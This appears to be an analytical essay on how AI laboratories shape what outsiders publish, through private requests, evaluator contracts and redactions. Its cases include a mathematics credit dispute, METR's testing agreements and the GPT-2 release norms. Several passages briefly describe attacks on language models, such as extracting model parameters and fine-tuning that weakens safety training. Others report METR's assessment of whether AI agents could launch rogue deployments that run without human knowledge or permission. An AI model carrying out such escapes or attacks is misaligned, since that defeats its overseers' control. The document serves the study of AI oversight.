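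The dispute was about credit and timing, and nobody argued that either proof was dangerous. Both proposals had Buckmaster and Alpöge publishing their own result. Other mathematicians also treated the dispute as a question of credit. The European Mathematical Society (2026) stressed that OpenAI's solution followed a strategy close to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. The only thing anyone might have discouraged Buckmaster from publishing was his account of the calls. The case is therefore an unusual example of a request to withhold, but it is useful for testing definitions because both sides have publicly described what they said in private.

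| Reported statement | Who reports it | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Offer of computing power, alongside a request for details | Buckmaster | Inducement if one depended on the other; otherwise a courtesy |
| Recognition of the pair's priority in a joint announcement | OpenAI, Bubeck | Inducement to coordinate timing |
| The pair publish first and OpenAI follows | Buckmaster, Altman | Inducement, if publishing second was a concession by OpenAI |
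| Sole or lead authorship for Buckmaster | Buckmaster, Bubeck, Altman | Inducement |
| Support for the pair's claim to the Clay prize | Altman | Inducement |
| Alpöge should not be an author | Buckmaster; Bubeck, for OpenAI's proof only | A condition on an inducement, with a reason attached |
| The question about ruining a career | Buckmaster, Bubeck | Pressure or a warning, depending on the meaning |
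| No longer having to be "nice" | Buckmaster | Pressure, but vague |

Calling the offers inducements assumes a baseline that Buckmaster might reject. By 6 September OpenAI had a finished proof and could have published it without telling anyone, so letting the pair go first and sharing the credit would have left them better off than that. But in August they had been writing up their result and, as far as Buckmaster knew, almost nobody else was on the same path. Compared with that position, OpenAI took away their lead and then offered some of it back, which is the kind of offer Zimmerman worried about. The table's classification still holds because *B* is the outsider's position without the request, and the race had already happened when the calls took place. Whether OpenAI should have raced is a separate question. The company says it saw none of the pair's work before they released it and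 that the proofs differ significantly, while Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs.

The condition about Alpöge passes the publicity test in one sense, since Bubeck has publicly stated his reason. He said that the pair had used internal Anthropic models on the Euler proof, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic, and that he did not know how to handle giving OpenAI's internal technology to a rival's employee. A company may reasonably worry about that, but it is a weaker reason for keeping someone's name off a mathematics paper. In a post collected in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), Alpöge wrote that someone had offered a Millennium Prize if he would come off the paper. If true, this would make the inducement larger, but nobody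 else has confirmed it. Altman says OpenAI would suggest the pair for the prize, and in any case the Clay Institute decides who gets it.

Whether the career remark was a warning or a threat depends on who would do the ruining. If Bubeck meant that mathematicians think badly of people who make unfounded accusations, he was giving a warning, and a rather patronising one. If he meant that he or OpenAI would do it, he was making a threat. Buckmaster says he asked about this at the time, pointing out that he was an academic, and that Bubeck answered with the remark about being nice. If Buckmaster reports it correctly, that answer makes a threat more likely, because it is about what Bubeck himself might do. But "not nice" could mean just withdrawing the offers, which would only have put Buckmaster back at *B*. TNW reports that Buckmaster describes the career remark as a threat, but his statement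 does not use the word, and TNW's report of Bubeck's reply includes no answer to the later remark. Bubeck's apology is consistent with either meaning, though it does show that the career remark badly failed the publicity test.

Buckmaster made a conditional threat too. He said he would go public if OpenAI went ahead, which would leave the company worse off than if he had said nothing. By the same test this was pressure, and Bubeck evidently took it that way. But Buckmaster was threatening to tell people what he believed had happened, and a threat like that keeps information from the public only if it works.

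Buckmaster refused, so on Nozick's account nobody coerced him. As a university professor, he could refuse more easily than a doctoral student hoping for a job at OpenAI. But he still depended on the company for tools, because he and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, its coding assistant. OpenAI says it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem, but "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, asked what happens when the company that supplies scientists with research tools can also outspend them on the same problem. At a press conference, OpenAI said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

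The calls seem to have brought publication forward. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results on the night of 7 September. Buckmaster called the write-up of the Euler proof "AI slop" and blamed outside pressure for the haste. The longer-term effect could be the opposite. According to Live Science, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told followers that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to solve a problem before the original researchers finish. Tao worried that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas. If they do, they will be withholding findings because of what laboratories can do, even though no laboratory asked them to.

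### Requests in security research

Few other cases are on record, partly because a successful private request leaves little evidence. Three from 2024 to 2026 come from security research, and none of them involves a startup or hobbyist with a model to release.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that paying customers could recover part of a secret model just by sending it queries. For under $20, the researchers extracted the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5, the number of values it uses internally to represent each piece of text, which gives a clue to its total size. OpenAI approved the extraction beforehand and helped confirm that it had worked. OpenAI and Google both changed their services afterwards to make the attack harder.

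The team published the method but not the width of GPT-3.5. Its web page, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attributes the omission to a disclosure agreement and says that OpenAI confirmed the number was correct. The researchers therefore withheld a finding under an agreement with a laboratory, although they were not all outsiders in the usual sense, since nine of the fourteen worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. It is unclear who proposed the omission. It was induced if OpenAI made it a condition of approving the test, or the result of persuasion if OpenAI explained why the number was sensitive and the researchers agreed. The motive is also uncertain, because companies keep such figures secret for commercial reasons as well as safety ones. Readers at least know that the team left the number out.

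In 2025 another group told OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks that weaken a model's safety training by training it further on apparently harmless data. The researchers first reported the problem to OpenAI on 17 January, and OpenAI paid them a bounty on 21 February. Their paper, *No, of Course I Can!* (2025), includes statements endorsed by each company that it "gave us permission to publish". There is no sign that either company asked them to withhold anything, so this was not persuasion, and a bounty for reporting a flaw is not an inducement unless it buys a decision about publishing. Still, the word "permission" implies that the companies could have refused, and it's hard to tell whether the researchers believed this or were being polite.

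A case from July 2026 comes closer to a refusal. In *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes reporting to OpenAI a flaw that apparently exposed one user's private data to another. OpenAI accepted the report through Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes rewarding people who find flaws, and paid $2,000. According to Uzonyi, OpenAI had not approved publication because it was still analysing the problem after the fix, and had cleared only one sentence, which said that the author had submitted a successful report and received an award.

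The only source for this is Uzonyi, but OpenAI could give the stated reason publicly, at least for a while, because a company may need time after a repair to check that it worked. The reason gets weaker the longer the analysis goes on, and Uzonyi mentions no end date. The $2,000 looks like an inducement if OpenAI paid it partly for silence. But if the programme's terms already required approval before publication, OpenAI could rely on a contract and did not have to persuade or pay Uzonyi to keep quiet.

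## Contracts that limit what outside testers may publish

Contracts matter even more for organisations that test unreleased models. These organisations sign before they see the model, and the contract may give the laboratory publication control, which is the right to review, cut, delay or block what the tester publishes.

### How a tester gets access

A laboratory runs its unreleased models on its own computers. Outsiders cannot download the weights or buy an account, so testers need the laboratory's permission and must accept its conditions first.

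METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has tested models in partnership with laboratories since 2023. According to METR (2026), its staff give each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Only the few researchers on an evaluation can see what the model writes or know the developer's name and the timing of the test. METR also warns staff that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information. Outsiders may therefore not know that a test is taking place.

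Some testers now have access to much more than a model. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The wording of the contract determines what the laboratory can do with a tester's draft. A right to review lets the laboratory point out mistakes, but the tester decides what to change. A right of approval lets it stop the whole report. A right to redact lets it remove particular passages, and that right can be narrow (customer data, say) or broad enough to cover nearly everything the tester learned inside the company. If the laboratory has 30 days to comment, the tester loses a month, but if it has no deadline, it can block the report without ever refusing it.

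Contracts are harder to resist than requests, mainly because testers give up some control over a finding before they know what it is. Leahy, by contrast, had already built his model when people gave him reasons to withhold it. Offering testers access in return for signing is an inducement, but a tester who then publishes anyway breaks the contract and risks a lawsuit as well as the loss of access.

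The tester also cannot get the model elsewhere, because only the developer has it. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models and says it did 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. After a model is released, METR can test it without the developer's involvement, but by then the public is already using it.

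### METR's terms in spring 2026

METR negotiated looser terms for a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without any person's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

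Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the unedited reasoning the model writes before it answers, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored it. METR then wrote a private report for each company. METR also wrote the public report, and the companies decided which of their non-public information it could include. The companies received a draft a week before publication and could comment on it, but they had no right to approve it. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which required METR to submit its reports for approval.

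METR openly acknowledged the weaknesses of these terms. A company could silently leave the study any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether any company besides the four in the report took part and then withdrew. The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed these changes only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It said that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note.

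METR also admitted to holding back in ways that no contract required. It said that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies had made it less willing to argue over redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR listed this among the effects of needing to maintain those relationships, although leaving out a claim you cannot defend is ordinary good practice.

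Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that written standards cannot deal with the hope of future access. The paper criticises AEF-1, a set of independence rules from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who fears that a company will never hire him or invite him back unless his report is glowing. In a somewhat similar real case, one evaluator on METR's later assessment of Anthropic was talking to the company about a job. The AEF-1 checklist covers only whether evaluators work for the company at the time, so the recorded answer was "No". Bak-Coleman doesn't show that the job talks changed any finding, but a reader would want to know about them.

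### What Anthropic and OpenAI wanted in the autumn

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), the same people said that both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October.

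The sources may have had their own interest in how the talks turned out, but the companies' replies, as Stan summarises them, are far from a denial. Anthropic said that the description did not fit all of its work with evaluators, and that those it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and decisions about what to publish. It said it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

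A right to sign off a report is editorial control, even if temporary. Anthropic may have wanted to stop inexperienced evaluators from making mistakes, but it could do that by commenting on a draft, as the companies did in METR's pilot. The sign-off rule probably applied to Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. In September, Anthropic had named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one whose staff work inside the company they evaluate. Anthropic also pays for that work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

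Stan also mentions a contract that Reuters had seen. According to the contract, laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Taken literally, this gives evaluators more freedom to publish than any terms METR has described. Stan does not name the laboratories, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the claim.

### Trade secrets and evidence of risk

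The companies worried mainly that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. This is reasonable, because few organisations can do the work and several of them deal with more than one laboratory. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and was announced by OpenAI as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over the firm.

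According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having laboratory employees watch the evaluators work, and barring people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Neither measure gives the company a say in what the evaluators publish. But employees may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is watching, and evaluators who can work at only one laboratory at a time are less able to compare several.

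The argument for editing testers' reports is that publishing a secret reveals it to every rival at once. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

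The same facts are often both a developer's secrets and evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, METR recommends that evaluators examine whether a developer's training hides signs of worse misbehaviour in its models, but an evaluator who finds that it does can hardly give the evidence without describing the training.

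Readers can understand a financial auditor's short opinion without seeing the evidence because accountants have largely agreed on how to measure a company's profits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no comparable agreement exists for the risk that people lose control of AI. There are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could check. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk about auditing, and that other researchers need to see the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusion to develop any standards.

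That argument is persuasive for as long as the methods stay unsettled, because two competent evaluators could look at the same evidence and disagree.

### How the talks came out

One of Reuters' sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. A week later, having joined other companies in a White House pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, sets out the terms. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it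 does not reveal the redacted information.

These terms are close to what Amodei had promised, but the first big publication afterwards showed how much a company can remove even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

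That reason passes the publicity test, since Anthropic stated it openly. But keeping such information from spreading can both help prevent a race between laboratories and help a company stay ahead, and readers cannot tell which purpose explains a particular cut. A second opinion would be useful because, as METR added, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The cuts did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

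METR and Anthropic describe the redaction right differently. Anthropic spoke of narrow categories, while METR said the company could redact any non-public information in its post. METR says this assessment took place from August to October, so an older agreement may have governed it.

| Arrangement | Company approval | What the company may cut | What readers learn about cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, spring 2026 (METR) | Not required | Any non-public information about itself | Only cuts METR judges highly relevant |
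| New evaluators at Anthropic (Stan) | Required at first | Not reported | Not reported |
| Evaluators at OpenAI (Stan) | Not for whole reports | Secret details | Evaluators may report large cuts |
| METR at Anthropic, as announced in October (Сизов) | Not required | Narrow categories fixed in advance | METR may describe and criticise them |
| Assessment of Anthropic, November (METR) | Not reported | Any non-public information | METR may disclose cuts and whether findings depended on them |

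### What a reader can know

Under their agreement with OpenAI, Carlini and colleagues withheld only the width of GPT-3.5. Readers know what is missing and don't need it to accept that the method works. METR's November assessment is harder to judge because much more is missing. METR supplied a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing sensitive information.

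Redactions can also be reasonable. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) saw the private evidence and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Readers still had to trust METR, but they had its judgment as well as the company's.

Suppose evaluators run 100 tests and find a serious problem in 20, and laboratories privately persuade them not to report ten of those problems. Readers then see 90 reports that look clean, ten of which (11%) hide a problem. Unless the reports mark what was cut, readers can't tell which ten, and those who have never heard of such requests will probably trust all 90.

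Now suppose that the laboratories remove the same ten findings under contracts that require evaluators to mark every cut. They also remove harmless trade secrets from 40 of the 80 reports with no problem. The 40 clean reports without marks have nothing to hide. Of the 50 marked reports, ten (20%) hide a problem. Readers know which reports to suspect, but the routine cuts make the marks less informative. If evaluators may also say whether a cut affected their conclusions, readers can separate the ten from the other 40. METR's right to comment on redactions is therefore more useful to readers than marks alone.

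A contract that readers know about is much less useful if it does not require marks. Readers then have a reason to distrust every report from that laboratory, but they cannot tell from the contract which reports to distrust.

Redaction marks also don't show what evidence a company left out of its report from the start. METR reviewed another Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, that had no specific redactions for it to comment on. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

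The wording of a summary can also obscure information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from August, when Anthropic reported publicly that AI had greatly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording matched the central estimate but left out most of the uncertainty, and readers learned of the difference because an outsider had read both versions.

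Readers usually learn of an unwritten request only if one of the participants discloses it. Similarly, even under a good contract, they usually learn what an evaluator cautiously left out only if the evaluator tells them. For example, readers know only from METR itself that it dropped some unflattering claims.

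## When private requests amount to governance

A long series of private requests might amount to governance, though a single one would not. A request usually concerns one model or finding, and the outsider is free to ignore it, whereas a contract binds testers before they know what they will find.

Governance here means persistently steering other people's conduct towards a shared rule. If a laboratory employee phones a student and argues that her model would help scammers, that is advice, and it ends with the call. But suppose the employee phones every group that builds a similar model and tells each of them that responsible researchers wait until the laboratory has released its own. After a year, new groups start waiting before anyone phones them. The employee has threatened nobody, but people now follow a rule. This is governance, whether or not anyone had the right to set that rule.

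### Who may have which research output

Shevlane's thesis has a useful term for rules like this, "knowledge-control regime", which comes from Stephen Hilgartner's study of how scientists shared data in the Human Genome Project. It means the set of practices that determine who may have which research output, and on what terms. Examples include patents, military classification and a therapist's duty of confidentiality. A regime can rest on law or only on habit. Shevlane asks how worries about risk enter AI researchers' existing regimes, which give risk no particular role.

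Hilgartner uses the legal philosopher Wesley Hohfeld's terms to describe what people may do under a regime. If one scientist has a right to see another's data, the other has a duty to share it. If a scientist is merely free to publish something, which Hohfeld calls a privilege, nobody else has a right to prevent it.

In early 2019, anyone who built a copy of GPT-2 had the privilege of publishing it. OpenAI could object but had no right to stop them. Staged release could work only if other groups also held back, so in theory it relied on what Shevlane calls "some kind of duty" to do so. Persuading one student not to use her privilege creates no such duty, since she can still publish her next model and everyone else can publish theirs. The regime does change if researchers come to believe that they owe it to the field to wait.

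OpenAI did create some real duties that year, but by contract. It let four partner organisations study the larger versions of GPT-2 under an agreement that Solaiman and colleagues summarise. Partners had to report on their work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. They could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. These terms bound only the partners, so everyone else was still free to publish.

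### The argument premise by premise

The claim that private persuasion is a form of governance rests on four premises:

1. The laboratory makes its requests repeatedly.
2. The requests point to a common rule.
3. Other people treat the rule as binding.
4. Breaking the rule costs something.

The argument also holds only if people follow the rule because of the requests. Researchers might all be holding back for other reasons. The events of 2019 are the best available test, because Shevlane interviewed many of the people involved and several groups published their reasons.

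### More than five conversations

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, which is evidence of repeated contact but not of repeated requests. Shevlane describes only one conversation in detail, the call with Leahy. Nobody from OpenAI explicitly asked Leahy to withhold his model on that call.

The talks also seem to have been improvised. In November, Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they had been "largely unable" to find out how far replication efforts had got. Before announcing GPT-2, they had not known whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar. They recommended that laboratories experiment with ways of discussing unpublished work with one another.

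A company in that position will fail to reach some people. Zellers's team published Grover, its model for generating fake news, in May without first contacting OpenAI. Two graduate students at Brown University emailed some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice on building a copy and got no reply. They later published their model without speaking to OpenAI's policy team. A reply might have started a conversation like the one with Leahy.

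*GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that OpenAI posted updates during 2019 about its conversations with other groups. Outsiders could therefore learn that the talks were happening, but not what OpenAI was saying in them.

By November OpenAI had at least found most of the people it needed to talk to. Solaiman and colleagues thank Leahy, Zellers and both Brown students for comments on drafts of their report. They also thank people from Hugging Face and Salesforce, two companies that had built similar models. Some of these people had withheld their models and others had published them.

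### A rule about size

OpenAI never published a rule for other people's models. The clearest statement of such a rule came from Hugging Face, which was then building a conversational AI system and had trained its own GPT-2. Hugging Face is publicly committed to open-source AI, but in May 2019 it wrote that it was aligning itself with OpenAI by "not releasing a bigger model until they do". The Israeli company AI21 Labs similarly released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, equivalent in size to the versions of GPT-2 and Grover that were already public.

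In practice, the common rule was to publish no model larger than the largest one OpenAI had published. Anyone who follows this rule lets OpenAI decide when they can release their own model.

The rule was crude because it treated models of the same size as equally risky, even though Grover, which had learned from news articles, was better than GPT-2 at writing fake ones. The rule also applied only to weights. Zellers's team published its training code, which OpenAI had not done, and sent the largest Grover model to researchers who asked for it by email. As a security check, Zellers searched for their names on Google. The chip company NVIDIA trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of GPT-2, and withheld the weights but published the code. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, told Shevlane that a high school student with enough money could use that code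 to train such a model.

### Why groups held back

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished a rule from a shared habit. People who follow a rule think others ought to follow it too, and criticise those who don't. By that standard, the evidence from 2019 is mixed.

AI21 thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news compared with the benefits of better writing tools, and doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. It followed OpenAI anyway, out of "respect for our colleagues who have thought hard about these issues". Zellers thought the real danger was keeping the large models from researchers who could build defences. He still held back the largest Grover at first, because other language researchers had told him they were worried and he did not want to "rub people the wrong way".

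These two cases are the best support for the premise that people treated the rule as binding, because AI21 and Zellers complied, at least for a while, despite rejecting the reasons for withholding models. Someone who accepted those reasons would have withheld a model without any rule. But Zellers's team released its largest model in September, two months before OpenAI released its own, reasoning that other large models were already public. The team had also spent much of its time criticising OpenAI's approach and showed little sign of thinking that others had a duty to follow it.

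Hugging Face's reasons were closer to courtesy than to obedience. Someone from the company told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to release one of the largest models after borrowing so much from GPT-2, and that the company assumed OpenAI would publish its own soon anyway.

The explanation for why NVIDIA kept its model weights is second-hand. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, told Shevlane that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI had raised concerns. Cameron had some reason to believe that OpenAI's campaign was working. Robin, another OpenAI interviewee, pointed out that NVIDIA sells chips, so it gains more from making large models easy to train than from giving away a finished one. Both explanations could be right, and neither involves a private request.

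### What it cost to publish

Nobody could fine a group for publishing a large model, so the group mainly risked its reputation. Cameron said that OpenAI had "changed the press dynamics" by talking loudly about misuse for long enough. Ten years earlier a company could present any new AI system as good news, but by 2019 that was harder.

Google's treatment of the Brown students illustrates this drawback. The Google team that had lent chips to Leahy also gave the students free computing, worth about $500,000 at list price by their first estimate. According to Gokaslan, the team was happy to help but stressed that the students should release the model quietly, because it did not want another Leahy affair or a news story about "Google giving out lots of dangerous compute". This private request about publishing is more explicit than any that Shevlane attributes to OpenAI, and it came from a company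 that was helping the students undermine OpenAI's schedule.

Salesforce, a business software company, faced a different burden when it published a 1.6-billion-parameter model in September, because it had to explain its decision. *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* says the company first consulted the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and other organisations, and outside members of its own ethics council. In its paper, Salesforce argued that voluntary moratoriums by scientists could not adequately control misuse. It also asked users not to promote violence or hatred with the model, while admitting that the request had no legal force. These steps took a fair amount of work but were not much of a penalty.

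Large companies probably felt the risk to their reputations more than students did. They employ lawyers and publicists, and they can overrule their own researchers. Shevlane found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook all quietly withheld models because of risk. Two of these models, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters and a Microsoft model with 17 billion, date from early 2020. OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 by then, so the companies were no longer waiting for that release. They may have become more cautious in general, or they may have preferred to keep valuable models to themselves. Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers.

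Cameron attributed Microsoft's decision to worries about generated text, and was also in contact with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. If private conversations governed anyone's releases in this period, they were most likely conversations like these, between the policy staff of large companies. But Microsoft's position is very different from a student's or a startup's, and there is no public account of these conversations.

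### The dinner of March 2019

OpenAI also tried to discuss a common rule with the people who would have to follow it. In early March 2019, a few weeks after announcing GPT-2, it co-hosted a dinner with the Partnership on AI for researchers and corporate managers. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that the guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish the paper, code, data and trained model for an invented breakthrough that criminals might misuse, such as a system for generating video or one for finding software flaws.

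In a short survey afterwards, 20 researchers split into three sizeable groups. One thought openness was still best in almost all cases, another thought a review before publication might be useful, and the third preferred sharing within trusted circles. They largely agreed, however, that if the field restricted publication, it should have one standard procedure instead of leaving each organisation to invent its own.

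The dinner still had some influence. Lennon, an interviewee at the Partnership on AI, told Shevlane about a senior guest from a major company laboratory who had recently designed its process for reviewing papers before publication. The guest left keen to look into adding a check for malicious uses. The Partnership could not require anyone to add such a check. It published an account of the discussion within about a month.

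In June OpenAI and the Partnership began a joint project on publication norms. Solaiman and colleagues list Salesforce's decision to publish its model among the first trials of processes built on that project. Salesforce therefore followed the rule OpenAI was helping to write, which was to think carefully about the risks before publishing, even though it broke the rule about waiting for OpenAI.

### Courtesy and imitation

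A sceptic could say that all this was normal professional behaviour. Scientists often let a colleague go first, particularly when they have built on the colleague's work, and smaller groups copy the habits of prominent ones. Hugging Face said nearly as much. On this view, "governance" is too strong a word for a few companies' courtesy over six months.

People can govern through imitation, even though the sceptic is right about the motives. OpenAI wanted others to copy it, and its staff hoped researchers would change how they publish before the stakes were high. They spent nine months pursuing this through public posts, talks, contracts and a dinner. They were steadily steering researchers towards a shared rule, although the rule was vague and many people ignored it. Shevlane calls the result a partial success.

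OpenAI's private conversations probably had less influence than its February post. Leahy is the only person in Shevlane's account who spoke to OpenAI's policy staff about withholding a model and then withheld it, and it was a researcher from another organisation who changed his mind. Zellers's team made its decision without any prior contact with OpenAI. Hugging Face, AI21 and NVIDIA would probably have acted as they did even if OpenAI had spoken to nobody privately, but without the post they would have had no schedule to follow.

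The premise about causes therefore fails on the available evidence, and the premise about repeated requests remains unproven. There was a rough common rule, some groups felt bound by it, and breaking it had minor negative consequences. But OpenAI established the rule in public, where people could and did dispute it. An account from one of the five or more groups could change this assessment if it showed that OpenAI had pressed them all to wait.

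### Common rules in 2025 and 2026

The nearest recent equivalent of staged release is the limited preview, in which a company gives a new model to selected partners before selling it to everyone. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April 2026. In June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would also go to a small group first and that the federal government had asked for this, The Information reported. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) traced the request to two White House offices and called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

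That request fits the argument better than anything OpenAI did in 2019. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), a similar government directive had already forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models. Both companies complied, and a company that defies the White House can expect trouble. But here the laboratories were receiving requests rather than making them, and the public learned of the one to OpenAI almost immediately.

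When laboratories have held back their own models since then, they have announced it. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described a wider push in the industry to slow down at the time. In November Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei saying the delay could grow if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January. Other developers may copy these delays without being asked, as some copied OpenAI in 2019.

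Laboratories have argued openly, and mostly to governments, that the weights of powerful models should not be published. If they wanted to spread a rule among outsiders, this would be the obvious one. Amodei argues that developers cannot withdraw a model or repair its safeguards once the weights are out, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, reply that rules based on this argument could protect the largest companies from competition. Willison (2026) quotes an August statement in which Amodei and other prominent figures in AI also asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

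The field is far from agreeing on a rule against open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported in July that NVIDIA had announced an alliance that supports open models but does not oppose all closed ones. NVIDIA withheld its own weights in 2019, but its commercial interest has hardly changed, since every additional model creates demand for its chips. A startup privately asked to withhold its weights could now have the support of powerful companies if it refused.

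A laboratory can also steer outsiders without asking them for anything. In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board about releasing a model with roughly the abilities of GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI, a rival that favoured open models, or anyone else did. He expected the release to "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and to make it harder for new projects to get funding. The plan involved no request and no shared rule, so it was competition and not governance. The email, which Willison quotes, became public only in 2026, through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. That delay of more than three years is a good reason not to read much into the lack of evidence about private requests in 2025 and 2026.

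Contracts with testers are the best current candidate for private governance of outsiders, because their terms are similar across agreements and breaking them has serious consequences. But testers are bound by those terms because they signed them, so laboratories don't have to persuade them afterwards.

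## How much delay private persuasion achieves

Private requests could still delay the release of a model or finding, even if they don't amount to governance. A laboratory may want only a few extra months to study a model or let other people prepare for it. The length of the delay depends mostly on the people the laboratory fails to persuade.

### Why one refusal can undo many agreements

Once one group publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, so it hardly matters that nine other groups kept their copies private. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem through a hypothetical case. Several people, who all want what is best for the world, can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates the net benefit of publishing, with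 some random error, and publishes if the estimate is positive.

Suppose publication would in fact be harmful, and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. Each holds back with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1, this chance is about 41% for five independent groups and 88% for twenty. If a laboratory completely persuaded ten of the twenty, the chance would fall only to 65%.

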